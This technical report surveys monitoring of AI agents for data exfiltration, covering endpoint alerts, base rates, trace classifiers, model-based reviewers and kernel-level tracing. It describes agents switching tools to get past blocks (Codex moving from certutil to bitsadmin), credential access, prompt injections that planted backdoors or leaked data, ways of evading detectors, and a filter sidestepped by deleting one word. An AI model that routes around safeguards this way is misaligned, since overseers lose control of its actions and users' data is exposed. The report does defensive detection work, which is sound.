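In another example, OpenAI's Codex tried to download a Python installer from python.org, the language's official site. It first used certutil, a Windows program for managing certificates that can also fetch files. Sophos blocked the download. The agent tried again a second later and several more times ten minutes after that, then switched to bitsadmin, a Windows program for managing downloads. A different rule blocked that attempt too.

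Intruders often use programs that come with Windows, since these are already on the computer and administrators have legitimate uses for them. Security staff call this living off the land. A simple malicious script stops when its one method fails, so defenders have also treated a switch to another tool as a sign that a human intruder is in control. Coding agents switch tools too, because they look for a way around any error that prevents them from finishing a task.

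The address was the best evidence that Codex was doing ordinary work, but a rule based only on the choice of tool doesn't use it. The address still isn't proof, since an intruder might also want to install Python.

### Cases with no clear answer

Sophos couldn't establish that every agent was harmless. In one session, a user had started Claude Code with permission prompts turned off. It closed the user's browser, ran a script that read the browser's stored credentials, and listed the logins held by Windows Credential Manager. Sophos says the listing alone would be enough to get one of its analysts on a call. In another case, the coding agent Cursor tried to add a script that would run whenever the computer started. Sophos didn't have the script's contents and could only guess its purpose from the file name.

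Elastic, which also sells security software, investigated a more complicated case on a developer's Mac in July 2026. Programs running under Claude Code opened a tunnel that made a service on the laptop reachable from the internet. They sent a username and password to temporary public addresses, fetched figures on spending and advertising, and installed background jobs that would keep the tunnel open after a restart.

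This record could come from an intruder setting up lasting remote access, or from a developer who asked the agent to make a private dashboard accessible from another computer. Elastic found support for both explanations and advises investigators to write down both in such cases. The developer could probably have resolved the question quickly, but Elastic reports only what its software recorded.

### Why these figures give no false-positive rate

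Sophos's percentages show how the alerts divide among types of activity. To calculate a false-positive rate, we would also need the number of harmless agent sessions, including those that triggered no alerts. If agents on 73 machines triggered a blocking rule, that would be a serious nuisance among 1,000 machines with agents but negligible among 100,000. Sophos doesn't publish the total. It also doesn't report how many attacks its rules caught or missed during the week, so the true-positive rate is unknown.

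The sample covers only one week of Windows data from one company's customers. Sophos calls it a first pass and says the change in its customers' telemetry isn't large yet, though it considers the trend clear.

The rules also detect only some of the steps that can precede a leak. An assistant that emails the full meeting notes to Volono Labs doesn't decrypt passwords or download programs, so none of these examples would apply to it.

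### How the base rate determines precision

A detector with a fairly low false-positive rate can still produce mostly false alerts, because leaks are rare. The share of alerts that are real leaks (precision) depends on the share of all sessions that contain a leak (the base rate).

Of N sessions, πN leak data and (1 − π)N are harmless, where π is the base rate. The detector flags a share T of the leaking sessions (the true-positive rate) and a share F of the harmless ones (the false-positive rate).

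true alerts = πTN

false alerts = (1 − π)FN

Dividing the true alerts by all alerts removes N and gives a form of Bayes' theorem:

precision = πT / (πT + (1 − π)F)

In an invented example, a company's agents run 10,000 sessions a day, of which 10 leak data, so π is 0.001. A detector with a true-positive rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 2% flags 8 of the 10 leaks and about 200 of the 9,990 harmless sessions. Only 8 of the roughly 208 alerts are real, so precision is about 4%.

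Half the alerts are real when the detector raises equal numbers of true and false alerts. Setting (1 − π)F equal to πT gives a false-positive rate of F = 0.0008 / 0.999, or about 0.08%.

| False-positive rate | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8 | 200 | 4% |
| 1% | 8 | 100 | 7% |
| 0.1% | 8 | 10 | 44% |
| 0.08% | 8 | 8 | 50% |
| 0.01% | 8 | 1 | 89% |

Catching more leaks barely improves precision. If the detector flagged all 10 leaks but still had a false-positive rate of 2%, its precision would rise only to about 5%. Raising the alarm threshold lowers the false-positive rate, but it usually lowers the true-positive rate too. The total variation bound limits how far the true-positive rate can exceed the false-positive rate in any given log.

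We can also write the formula in terms of odds. Before any alert, the odds that a session contains a leak are 1 to 999. An alert multiplies them by T/F, which is 40 here, so they become about 1 to 25. If harmless agents set off a rule as often as leaking ones do, T/F is 1 and the alert provides no information. The behaviour that Sophos recorded can therefore weaken a rule even if it still catches every intruder it caught before.

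### Axelsson's warning from 2000

The problem is older than AI agents. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* applied the same reasoning to ordinary computer networks in 2000. The base-rate fallacy is judging a positive result by the accuracy of the test while ignoring how rare the condition is. In Axelsson's example, a medical test is 99% accurate for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, and someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

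He then considered a small site with a few dozen computers that produces a million log records a day. He assumed two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, so 2 in 100,000 records belonged to an intrusion. With perfect detection and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, about two-thirds of the alarms would be real. If the detector caught 70% of intrusions instead, that share would fall only to 58%. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, even perfect detection would give a precision of about 2%.

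Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate limits a detector's usefulness more than its ability to recognise intrusions does. Several systems whose published results he reviewed had false-alarm rates 10 to 1,000 times too high for his example. Modern detectors of hijacked agents face the same problem. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) calculated that one of their detectors would have a precision of 7.6% if 2% of sessions were attacked.

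A precision of 50% may still be too low. Axelsson found no experiments on how security staff respond to false alarms, so he relied on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills. These suggested that most people would stop trusting an alarm by the time half its warnings were false. The 0.08% target is therefore probably too generous for alerts that somebody has to read.

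### What counts as one event, and as a leak

A false-positive rate is hard to interpret without knowing what counts as one event. Axelsson treated ten log records as one event and acknowledged that a different choice might suit other detectors. For agents, the choice is often between a single tool call and a whole session. Suppose a session contains 50 tool calls and a detector wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless calls. If its errors are independent, it will flag 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5%, of harmless sessions. That is about 60 times the target of 0.08%, even though the rate per call is close to the target.

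The base rate is even less certain, and it depends on what a company counts as a leak. Thefts are presumably rare, but over-sharing may be common. If 1 in 20 sessions over-shared data, a detector with the same error rates would raise 400 true alerts and 190 false ones, for a precision of 68%. A detector that is nearly useless for finding thieves could therefore work well for finding careless agents, if it can recognise over-sharing.

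### Exempting known agents

A company can quickly get rid of false alerts by telling its security software to ignore known agents and any programs they start, but this also removes the true alerts from those agents. A hijacked agent runs under the same trusted program as a harmless one, and the code in a malicious skill may too. Every session in the worked example belongs to an agent, so a full exemption would remove all 200 false alerts and all 8 true ones.

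An attacker can also start the exempted program, as the malicious script did in the Nx attack. Exempting everything the agents did would have hidden their search for secrets but not the upload, because ordinary code carried that out.

Some agent vendors ask for a more limited exemption. Cursor's *Endpoint Security Configuration* asks customers to exclude its programs and folders from their security products, because scanning each file can slow start-up so much that the agent fails. It calls this low-risk because the files are signed programs and bundled code. But the Windows list also includes the folder for user data and settings, which doesn't fit that description. The request concerns file scanning, so a company could grant it and still keep its rules about behaviour. It should check that its security product separates the two, since settings differ between products.

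The Hacker News (2026) suggests exempting agents only from certain execution rules. A company could limit the exemption to programs started by a known agent, to the agent's working folder, or to downloads from reputable addresses. The last condition would have let Codex download Python from python.org while still blocking the same command if it downloaded from an unknown site. It would also allow downloads of malicious files from any reputable site where strangers can upload them.

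This compromise might not remove many false alerts, because execution rules accounted for only 28.8% of the blocking hits in Sophos's data. If exemptions removed the same share of false alerts in the worked example without removing any true ones, about 142 false alerts would remain each day and precision would rise from about 4% to 5%.

### Keeping the rules

Keeping every rule preserves the chance of catching a hijacked agent, but someone has to review every alert. At ten minutes per alert, finding the eight leaks among the 208 daily alerts in the worked example would take about 35 hours, more than a full day's work for four people. Reviewers would probably also become less careful as false alerts accumulated.

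Blocking rules can also prevent people from working. In *False Positive*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user reports that SentinelOne's security software repeatedly quarantined Google's coding agent Antigravity as ransomware. The user suspects that the agent's automated commands and rapid file creation set off the alarm. This is one person's account, but a developer in that position has reason to ask for a broad exemption.

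The acceptable precision depends on what happens after an alert. A rule that blocks an action automatically doesn't have to take up an analyst's time. In the worked example, it would interrupt 25 harmless sessions for every leak it caught. That is worthwhile if the leak would do more harm than the 25 interruptions, as it may well when it would expose production passwords and each interruption lasts a few minutes. The calculation changes if the software quarantines the whole agent.

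This favours keeping the rules that block access to stored credentials, as The Hacker News also recommends. Sophos likewise wants to adjust some rules for known agents and keep others, because decrypting browser passwords is risky whoever does it. A few narrow exceptions still make sense. Elastic notes that Claude Code's documented behaviour includes reading its own login token from the Mac's Keychain. A company could permit access to that item without letting the agent read the rest.

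Routine activity can be logged without triggering an alert. Elastic recommends treating records of agents starting other programs as context until secrets, tunnels or lasting changes to the computer appear in the same session. Combining signals can help a lot. If two independent rules each had the error rates in the worked example, a session that triggered both would have about a 62% chance of containing a leak. Real rules are seldom independent, though, because an agent that decrypts browser data to log in to a website may trigger several of them for the same harmless reason.

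Blocking one method may also lead an agent to try another, as Codex did with its download tools. If an agent can't decrypt the browser's passwords, it may look for the same login in a configuration file, and reading that file looks like opening any other file in the project.

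## Detectors that read the agent's tool calls

An agent's trace can often show why it opened a file and what it did with the contents, which endpoint software usually can't show. Several research groups have built detectors that read these traces. Most look for hijacked agents in general, not just ones that leak data.

### What a trace contains

A full trace holds more than tool calls. Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026), in *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, log an agent's actions and their outcomes, its written reasoning, and the data it exchanged with outside resources. The software that runs the agent can record all of this, but a gateway between the agent and its connectors can record the calls but not the reasoning.

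OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that sets common formats for software records. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation and its start and end times. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* define one kind of span for model calls and another for tool executions. The table shows the email about Ana Ruiz's support tickets as a tool-execution span.

| Field | Value for the email | Recorded by default |
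|---|---|---|
| Operation | Execute a tool | Yes |
| Tool name | Send email | Yes |
| Call identifier | A code that also appears in the model's request for the tool | Yes, if available |
| Tool type and description | A function that sends email | Yes, if available |
| Error type | Empty, since the call succeeded | Only after an error |
| Arguments | The recipient, subject and text | No |
| Result | The mail service's confirmation | No |

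The recipient is one of the arguments, so with these defaults the trace wouldn't show whether the agent emailed Ana Ruiz or her landlord. OpenTelemetry leaves the content out because it is often large and sensitive.

Traces can also have gaps. OpenTelemetry said in November 2026 that someone has to write recording code for each agent framework, test it, and maintain it as the framework changes. Developers may have to add records by hand for tools that their own application runs. OpenTelemetry's GenAI conventions are also unfinished. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), published by a company that sells agent software, reports that the project moved the conventions to a separate repository in June 2026 and had made no official release by 21 August.

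Even a complete trace covers only what passes through the agent's software. An attacker who calls a service directly with a stolen token does not appear in the trace. If the agent runs a script from a malicious skill, the trace contains the command and its output but not the files the script opened, which only the operating system can record.

A hijacked agent with a shell might also edit a trace stored on the same computer. Zhang and colleagues therefore send each record to a separate log that the agent can add to but can't read or change. The agent could still write misleading reasoning, but it couldn't remove the tool call that followed.

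### Sensitive read, then outward send

The detectors that need the least compute use fixed rules. A single-event rule checks one tool call, such as a shell command that deletes a database. A sequence rule checks a call against earlier ones in the same session. For data theft, the obvious sequence is reading sensitive data and then sending data out.

How well this rule works depends on the agent's job. The support agent reads a customer record before almost every email, so the rule would flag the correct session with Ana Ruiz as well as the one that leaked data. If it applied only when the recipient wasn't the customer in the record, it would still flag every legitimate email to a courier or lawyer. A coding agent seldom has a reason to upload a file after reading a password, so the basic rule should produce fewer false alerts for that agent.

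The rule would have missed the NordLayer case because the passwords went to the model provider in the context, not through a second tool call.

An attacker can also avoid a rule by disguising a command or using a tool that the rule doesn't name. Some researchers have therefore trained classifiers on harmless and attacked sessions.

### A classifier trained on tool calls

In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, Zavrak (2026) tested how much of a trace such a classifier needs. The study first turns each session into a graph, with one point for every tool call. It links each call to the next one, and to any later call whose arguments repeat text from near the start of the earlier call's result, which suggests that the agent passed data between them.

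Each point then gets a set of numbers that describe the call. The metadata version uses the tool's name, the length of the result and a hash of the arguments, which is a short code calculated from their text. The content version uses one sentence embedding for the arguments and one for the result. A sentence embedding is a list of numbers designed so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. A graph neural network then combines each call's numbers with those of the calls linked to it and classifies the whole session as harmless or attacked.

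The main test used RAS-Eval, a benchmark with 80 tasks, 34 tools, 605 harmless sessions and 3,797 attacked ones. Zavrak trained the classifier on 70% of the tasks, used 10% to decide when to stop training, and tested it on the remaining 20%. The results are AUROC scores, which measure the chance that a detector scores a random attacked session above a random harmless one, with 0.5 equivalent to guessing.

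| Classifier | What it read | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Graph neural network | Metadata | 0.640 |
| Graph neural networks, three designs | Content | 0.891 to 0.917 |
| Neural network without the graph | Content | 0.896 |
| Logistic regression | Content | 0.917 |
| XGBoost, which combines many decision trees | Content | 0.975 |

The content of the tool calls mattered far more than the design of the classifier. RAS-Eval's attacks mostly change what the agent sends or receives, not the sequence of tools it uses, so metadata contains little that a classifier can use. The graph also added little, since logistic regression without it matched the best graph network.

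Despite the 0.975, the detector could raise too many false alerts to be ready for use. XGBoost caught 92.7% of attacks and wrongly flagged 7.1% of harmless sessions. At the invented company with 10,000 sessions a day and 10 leaks, those rates would produce about 9 true alerts and 709 false ones, for a precision of about 1.3%.

The default OpenTelemetry record contains even less than Zavrak's metadata, because it has the tool's name but neither a hash of the arguments nor the length of the result. (The spans for model calls may include token counts, which would give a rough idea of the length.)

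### Recognising the task instead of the attack

When Zavrak divided the sessions at random instead of by task, the AUROC with metadata alone rose from 0.640 to 0.898, using the same model and data. With content, it rose from 0.891 to 0.992.

A random split can put sessions of the same task in both the training and the test data. Different tasks use different tools, so a classifier can identify a task from its training data and predict the label that task's sessions usually had. This works in a benchmark where the share of attacked sessions varies from task to task, but it wouldn't help a company whose attackers could interfere with any task. A published AUROC for a trace detector is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the data was split.

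Training also requires labelled attacks. One of the graph networks reached an AUROC of 0.944 with all the labels, but only 0.800 with a tenth of them. Zavrak tried to reduce the need for labels by first training the network on unlabelled harmless sessions, but with a tenth of the labels that version reached only 0.686. This is discouraging for companies, which usually have a long history of harmless sessions and few confirmed leaks.

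### Two limits of the RAS-Eval result

RAS-Eval includes attacks other than exfiltration. In 81.9% of all its attacks, the attacker tampers with both the arguments and the results of tools. In 11.1%, only the results are false, as when a server reports that a safety check passed although it failed. Such an attack can do serious harm without exfiltrating any data.

The remaining 7.2% change only the arguments. These are probably the most similar to the leak to Ana Ruiz's landlord, where the agent read the right records and then wrote the wrong email. They were also the hardest to detect. In one test run, a graph network caught 86.9% of the combined attacks but only 21 of the 57 argument-only attacks (36.8%). Zavrak attributes this to small changes, such as one different file path, that barely alter the embedding. The classifier also read only the first 512 characters of each text, so it would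 miss a confidential line near the end of a long email.

The second limit is that the harmless sessions come from eight language models, but every attacked session comes from one, glm-4-flash. A classifier that reads content could score well by learning to recognise that model's style. Zavrak found that metadata couldn't identify the model, so this problem could inflate the content results without inflating the metadata results, and may explain part of the gap between them. There were too few harmless sessions from glm-4-flash to run the whole test on that model alone.

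Detection was weaker on ATBench, a second benchmark with shorter sessions and subtler attacks. The best classifier there reached an AUROC of 0.784 and flagged 21.1% of harmless sessions.

### High scores and rare attacks

Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of trace detectors, including Zavrak's. In test sets that also contained normal sessions, attacks or anomalies made up 16.5% to 86.3% of the samples. None of the evaluations varied that share to see how the detector would perform if attacks were rare. Only one tested its detector against attackers who adapt to it.

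AUROC can't reveal this problem because it compares attacked and harmless sessions in pairs, regardless of how common each is. Abbasi and colleagues measured the effect using AgentDrift, a benchmark of 12,536 synthetic sessions in areas such as email, banking and coding. One of their detectors used logistic regression on how often the agent called each tool and on ten simple features, such as session length and result length. It had an AUROC of 0.879.

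They set the alarm threshold to flag 80% of the attacked sessions in the training data. On new sessions, the detector caught 77.1% of attacks and wrongly flagged 19.2% of harmless sessions. If 2% of sessions were attacked, an analyst would receive 203 alerts per 1,000 sessions, and the precision would be 7.6%, or 12.2 false alerts for every true one. If only one session in 1,000 were attacked, the precision would fall to 0.4%.

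Precision also depended on the type of harmless session. The benchmark includes some harmless sessions that were deliberately made hard to classify. At the 2% attack rate, precision was 11.7% when the test used only ordinary harmless sessions and 3.9% when it used only the hard ones. A company whose agents often do unusual but legitimate work should expect precision closer to the lower figure.

A neural network that read the order of the tool calls did better, with an AUROC of 0.936 and a precision of 23.8% at the same attack rate. This seems to conflict with Zavrak's finding, since neither detector read any content beyond tool names, argument counts and text lengths. But a detector can recognise many AgentDrift attacks by the length of the tool results, which seems to be a side effect of how a language model generated the data. When Abbasi and colleagues lengthened the injected results by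 1,200 characters, the logistic regression caught 3.3% of attacks, down from 77.1%, and the neural network caught none. They didn't check whether the longer injections would still fool an agent, but an attacker who controls a web page can easily make it longer, so a detector shouldn't depend on length.

### New tools and a new benchmark

Companies keep adding connectors, so an agent may use tools that were not in a detector's training data. Abbasi and colleagues simulated this by hiding tool names in the test data. With every name hidden, the neural network's AUROC fell from 0.936 to 0.674. At its original threshold, the share of harmless sessions it flagged rose from 4.5% to 73.7%. Once about half of the tool calls used unfamiliar tools, it no longer outperformed simpler detectors.

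The researchers easily fixed part of this problem by randomly hiding some tool names during training. The network learned to handle unknown tools, and its false-positive rate stayed between 5.3% and 7.0%. Its AUROC still fell to 0.794 when all the names were hidden.

Performance fell further on a different benchmark, AgentDojo, which contains recorded sessions of agents handling tasks such as email, travel and banking, with attacks in some sessions. None of the detectors trained on AgentDrift did better than chance on it, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.52. Detectors of the same types reached 0.741 to 0.996 when the researchers trained them on other AgentDojo tasks, so a classifier can detect AgentDojo attacks if it has been trained on similar ones.

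A simple text classifier scored 0.999 on AgentDrift and 0.996 when trained within AgentDojo, but 0.520 when trained on AgentDrift and tested on AgentDojo. On each dataset, it could score almost perfectly by learning patterns that came from how the researchers had made the data. In AgentDrift's training data, the text "2026" appears in 74.2% of ordinary harmless sessions and 4.6% of attacked ones. In AgentDojo, at least one of five fixed phrases used by the attackers appears in 99.6% of the compromised sessions and in none of the harmless ones.

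A real attacker wouldn't use those phrases. These results suggest that a vendor's score on a public benchmark is weak evidence of how well its detector will work on a customer's own agents. They don't prove that trained detectors always fail in a new setting, because they come from only two benchmarks and the transfer test ran in one direction.

### A second model that reviews actions

A language model can judge an agent's actions without examples from the particular company or benchmark. AlignmentCheck, part of Meta's LlamaFirewall security software, gives a second model the user's request and the agent's actions so far to check whether the latest action serves a goal the user didn't set. It repeats this check at every step and flags the session if any step fails.

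The reviewer reads tool names and arguments but not tool results. This helps protect it from prompt injection, because the hostile web page or email that misled the agent is in a result. Hostile text could still reach the reviewer if the agent copied it into an argument.

Abbasi and colleagues ran AlignmentCheck's published prompt on the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B and Anthropic's commercial Claude Sonnet 5.5. The last column gives the precision if 2% of sessions were attacked.

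| Reviewer and benchmark | AUROC | Attacked sessions flagged | Harmless sessions flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 on AgentDojo | 0.930 | 90.0% | 17.3% | 9.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AgentDojo | 0.934 | 88.3% | 3.8% | 32.0% |
| Llama 3.3 on AgentDrift | 0.856 | 84.7% | 22.1% | 7.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AgentDrift | 0.817 | 87.4% | 31.3% | 5.4% |

The reviewer clearly outperformed the detectors trained on AgentDrift when tested on AgentDojo, although Meta had evaluated the prompt on AgentDojo and may have improved it with that benchmark in mind. With Llama as the reviewer, more than nine in ten alerts would still be false. With Claude, about two in three would be false on AgentDojo, but Claude did worse than Llama on AgentDrift, so a company can't assume that a more capable reviewer will raise fewer false alerts.

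The 32% is also imprecise because it depends on how many harmless sessions Claude flagged, which was about 15 out of only 392. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 20% to 59%. Claude also declined to review some steps, and the test counted each refusal as a flag. Without the refusals, Claude would have flagged 2.8% of the harmless sessions.

AlignmentCheck's test isn't suited to every kind of leak. If an assistant pastes all its meeting notes into the summary for Volono Labs, it is pursuing the goal its user set, so the reviewer may well approve. The same problem arises when the harmful instruction comes through the user, as in Anthropic's internal exercise with the cloud credentials. To catch these leaks, a reviewer would have to determine whether the recipient should have the data, which depends on facts that may not be in the trace.

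### A cheap gate before the review

Reviewing every action with a language model is expensive, so Zhang and colleagues at Purdue University tried using rules to choose which actions a model should review. The first stage, called the gate, checks each pending action against rules about single events and rules about sequences of events. If a rule fires, the software holds the action while a language model examines it together with the agent's recent history and assigned task.

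The reviewing model labels the action benign, suspicious or malicious. After one malicious label or three suspicious ones, the software flags the agent, blocks the action and stops the agent. A rule such as "sensitive read, then outward send" can be fairly broad in this design, because it only triggers a review.

A language model also writes the rules. It starts with one rule that sends every action capable of changing something or sending data out for review. In each round, it reads examples of missed attacks and false alarms, then proposes new rules and new instructions for the reviewer. The software keeps a proposal only if it raises this score:

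J = true-positive rate − false-positive rate − 0.1 × (cost ÷ starting cost)

After five rounds on the tuning data, the true-positive rate was 95.0% and the false-positive rate was 7.5%. The reviews used an average of 15,700 tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) per session, down from 34,300. That gives J = 0.950 − 0.075 − 0.1 × 0.458, or about 0.829, where 0.458 is the ratio of 15,700 to 34,300.

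The main test replayed sessions from OpenAgentSafety, a benchmark of workplace tasks in which an agent may cause harm through carelessness or because someone asked it to. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed 81 unsafe and 68 safe sessions, all from tasks not in the tuning data.

| Method | Unsafe sessions flagged | Safe sessions flagged | Reviews per session | Tokens per session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
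| Gate before tuning | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34,000 |
| Gate after tuning | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |

The tuned gate used 69% fewer tokens than reviewing every action, but missed about nine more unsafe sessions in every hundred. A company with 10,000 similar sessions a day would use 146 million tokens daily instead of 478 million. If 2% of its sessions were unsafe, precision would be about 20% with the tuned gate and 12% when reviewing every action.

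The improvement in false positives, from 11.8% to 5.9%, is a difference of four sessions out of 68 safe ones. On a separate validation set that Zhang and colleagues held back, the tuned gate flagged 24.2% of the safe sessions, twice as many as before tuning. That set happened to include harmless sessions that repeatedly looked suspicious to the reviewer. At the 24.2% rate, if 2% of all sessions were unsafe, only about 6% of flagged sessions would be unsafe.

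The detection rate also includes reviews that Anthropic's safety filters blocked, mostly when the trace contained something harmful. The researchers counted each block as a detection, and these make up 14 of the tuned gate's 59 detections. Without them the rate would be at least 55.6%, and possibly higher because the software stopped reviewing a session after a block. In one case the filter blocked a review over a request to take screenshots "silently", and the review went through once that word was removed.

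The model caught ten unsafe sessions only when it reviewed every action. In five of them, the gate let the crucial action through without a review. Two of these actions were browser clicks, which the benchmark recorded by the element's number on the page, not the button's text. Web agents can leak a lot through clicks, as the shopping agent test showed, and a rule can't recognise such a leak if the trace doesn't include what the agent clicked on.

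Zhang and colleagues also built two small simulations with several cooperating agents. In one, the closest of their tests to exfiltration, an outside attacker tried to obtain a secret key. The gate and reviewer flagged all ten attacks and none of the ten harmless sessions, and used 82% fewer tokens than a full review. This was an easy test, because the harmless sessions contained little that would trigger the gate. A better test would include agents that handle secret keys in their ordinary work.

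### Catching a leak before or after it happens

The gate, unusually, checks an action before the agent carries it out. Zavrak's classifier needs the complete graph of a session, so it can give a verdict only after the last tool call. The detectors tested by Abbasi and colleagues also scored finished sessions, including AlignmentCheck, although its design would let a company check each step as it happens. The detection rates for these methods therefore measure the share of attacks found afterwards, not how many leaks a company would have prevented.

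When data leaves in a single email, the alert comes too late. Ana Ruiz's landlord would already have her date of birth and payment history. The company could apologise and ask him to delete the message, but it couldn't take the information back.

Late detection is more useful when the leaked data is a password, since the company can change the password before anyone misuses it. It also helps when a leak continues. An alert after the first of NordLayer's ten sessions could have prevented the other nine.

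Checking a tool call before it runs makes the agent wait for the reviewer. Zhang and colleagues measured the tokens used but not this delay. A false alarm also stops the agent in the middle of a job, whereas a false alarm after the call has run only wastes an analyst's time. The reviewer also has less evidence, because the agent's next actions haven't happened yet. This may matter less for leaks, since the agent usually reads the sensitive data before sending it, and the pending call already contains the outgoing text.

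### The privacy cost of keeping the content

The detectors that read content need access to companies' most sensitive text. A full trace of the support agent's work would contain customers' phone numbers, complaints and payment histories. A coding agent's trace may contain passwords or API keys, and researchers found an Azure OpenAI key in one session log. Anyone who can search the traces could read data from many systems in one place, including data they aren't allowed to open in the original system.

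The agent resends its context at each step, so recording the model's input would store the same customer record many times. Recording only the arguments and results of tool calls avoids most of this duplication.

OpenTelemetry describes three ways to handle the content. A company can leave it out, which is the default, or store it in the trace, which suits systems still in testing. For production systems with large or sensitive traces, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the text separately and putting only a reference in the trace. Most staff could then use the trace to fix faults without seeing customers' data, while a detector and a few investigators had access to the text. The company would still have to protect the separate store and decide how long to keep the text.

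Software can also alter the content before storing it, for example by replacing a phone number with the words "phone number". A reviewer could still see that the agent had sent one to the landlord. But the software has to recognise sensitive data to replace it, which is hard in free text such as the remark about the lawsuit. A company that used Zavrak's method could instead calculate the embeddings during the session and then delete the text, but an analyst would have nothing to read when an alert arrived.

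Using a commercial model as the reviewer sends the arguments of the agent's tool calls to that model's provider, which may be a different company from the one that runs the agent. Without permission, this would itself be exfiltration under the definition used here. A company can avoid this by running an open model such as Llama 3.3 on its own machines, but on AgentDojo, Llama 3.3 flagged more than four times as many harmless sessions as Claude did.

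## Monitoring the computer and the network

An agent's trace doesn't show everything its shell commands set off. The operating system can record the files they open, the programs they start and the servers they contact, but it has no record of what the user asked for.

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) calls this the semantic gap. In its example, an agent tidying some code looks up documentation, reads a page with hidden instructions and inserts a back door. The application log shows that a script ran successfully, and the system log shows a shell writing to a file. Both records are accurate, but they would look much the same if the agent had only tidied the code.

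### How AgentSight joins the two records

AgentSight collects both kinds of record with eBPF, a feature of the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system). eBPF lets an administrator load a small program that the kernel runs whenever a chosen event occurs, such as a process opening a file. The kernel first checks that the program will finish and access only permitted memory, so a faulty monitor is unlikely to crash the machine.

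One AgentSight program records when processes start, open files and make network connections. Another attaches to the computer's encryption library and copies the agent's messages to the model before encryption and the model's replies after decryption. The agent needs no changes, but it has to use an encryption library that AgentSight can attach to.

AgentSight then looks for actions that a reply may have caused. It checks whether the process that acted descends from the agent, whether it acted within 100 to 500 milliseconds of the reply, and whether the reply mentioned the file, address or command it used. A second language model reads the joined record and judges whether the actions fit the task.

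Zheng and colleagues tested AgentSight on an agent that had to download and build a small program. The program's instructions led the agent to a web page with a hidden prompt, which made it send a list of the computer's user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37, and the reviewing model flagged an attack with high confidence.

That was a single attack with no harmless sessions for comparison, so it can't establish a true-positive or false-positive rate. The same trick may also work on the reviewing model, because the agent's messages to its model normally include the web pages it has read. AlignmentCheck withholds tool results from its reviewer to reduce this risk.

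Monitoring with AgentSight slowed Claude Code by 0.4% when it compiled a program, by 4.9% when it wrote code, and by an average of 2.9% over three tasks. Each figure comes from only three runs with AgentSight and three without. An agent may take a different number of steps on each run, so some of the difference could be chance.

### AgentLoupe's labels

AgentSight follows only the agent and the processes descended from it. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that AgentSight would miss. An agent adds an hourly job to cron, the Linux scheduler, and exits. An hour later, cron runs the job and gives the attacker remote control of the computer. The scheduler doesn't descend from the agent, and an hour is far outside AgentSight's time window.

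AgentLoupe also copies the model traffic and records system events, but it gives each exchange with the model a numbered label. A process passes its label to any process it starts and any file it writes. Another process that later opens or runs the file picks up the label and passes it to its own network connections. In the cron attack, the label moves from the agent to the script it wrote, then to the process that cron starts an hour later, and finally to that process's connection.

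If labels spread too freely, much of the computer's activity would soon be traced back to the agent. To prevent this, AgentLoupe starts a new label for each independent prompt and records any older label that influenced the session.

Bao and colleagues tested AgentLoupe on two staged attacks. In the first, AgentLoupe traced a delayed cron job to the exchange that had produced it. In the second, one session wrote a harmful instruction into AGENTS.md, a file that coding agents read when they start, and a later session followed it. AgentLoupe linked the two sessions through the file. Neither test sent data to an outsider, because the remote-control connection in the first led back to the same computer and the second only printed a message.

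The paper says AgentSight could not have made these links. That follows from AgentSight's design, but the researchers didn't run it on the two attacks. They also say they haven't measured how often AgentLoupe attaches a label wrongly or loses one.

In tests using Claude Code on one Linux machine, with five runs per task, AgentLoupe added 4.5% to the time needed for studying a repository, 8.0% for writing code and 7.7% for compiling, an average of about 6.7%. AgentSight added 4.5%, 2.5% and 1.7% for the same tasks. Passing labels between processes and files accounts for most of the difference.

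### Agent-Warden's marks

Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, follow only processes and files and don't read the model traffic. Each process or file either has a mark or doesn't, and the monitored agent starts with one. Marks spread by four rules:

1. A marked process marks every process it starts.
2. A marked process marks every file it writes.
3. A marked file marks every process that reads it.
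4. A marked process marks its parent when it exits.

The paper combines these rules in one equation:

τ(t+1) = τ(t) ∨ (τ(t) ⊗ C(t))

τ(t) is the list of marks before event t, with a 1 for each marked item and a 0 for each unmarked one. C(t) is a table that shows which item the event can carry a mark from and which other item it can carry it to. The multiplication ⊗ passes on the mark if the source has one. The ∨ ("or") keeps every existing mark, so an event can add marks but never remove them.

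The fourth rule keeps track of short-lived helper programs, but it can mark too much. If a user starts an agent from a terminal window, the terminal could become marked when the agent exits, and so could everything the user later starts from it. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the rule can produce false links.

In a test of Agent-Warden, an agent's script wrote a file and renamed it, and an unrelated monitoring script later read it. The application trace, recorded with the open-source tool Langfuse, didn't include the last step. Agent-Warden reconstructed the whole chain in all 120 runs, 30 for each combination of two software versions and two processor types. This is good evidence that the mechanism is reliable, but every run used the same prepared script, and the researchers didn't count how many unrelated processes were marked in normal use.

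Agent-Warden can't show that data left the computer, because it doesn't track network connections. It also loses its marks when the computer restarts, and sometimes when the kernel runs short of memory. AgentLoupe also keeps its labels in kernel memory, so a restart would presumably erase them.

| | AgentSight | AgentLoupe | Agent-Warden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the model traffic | Yes | Yes | No |
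| Records network connections | Yes | Yes | No |
| Follows a file to an unrelated process | No | Yes | Yes |
| Extra running time in its own tests | 0.4% to 4.9% | 4.5% to 8.0% | 0.2% to 3.5% |
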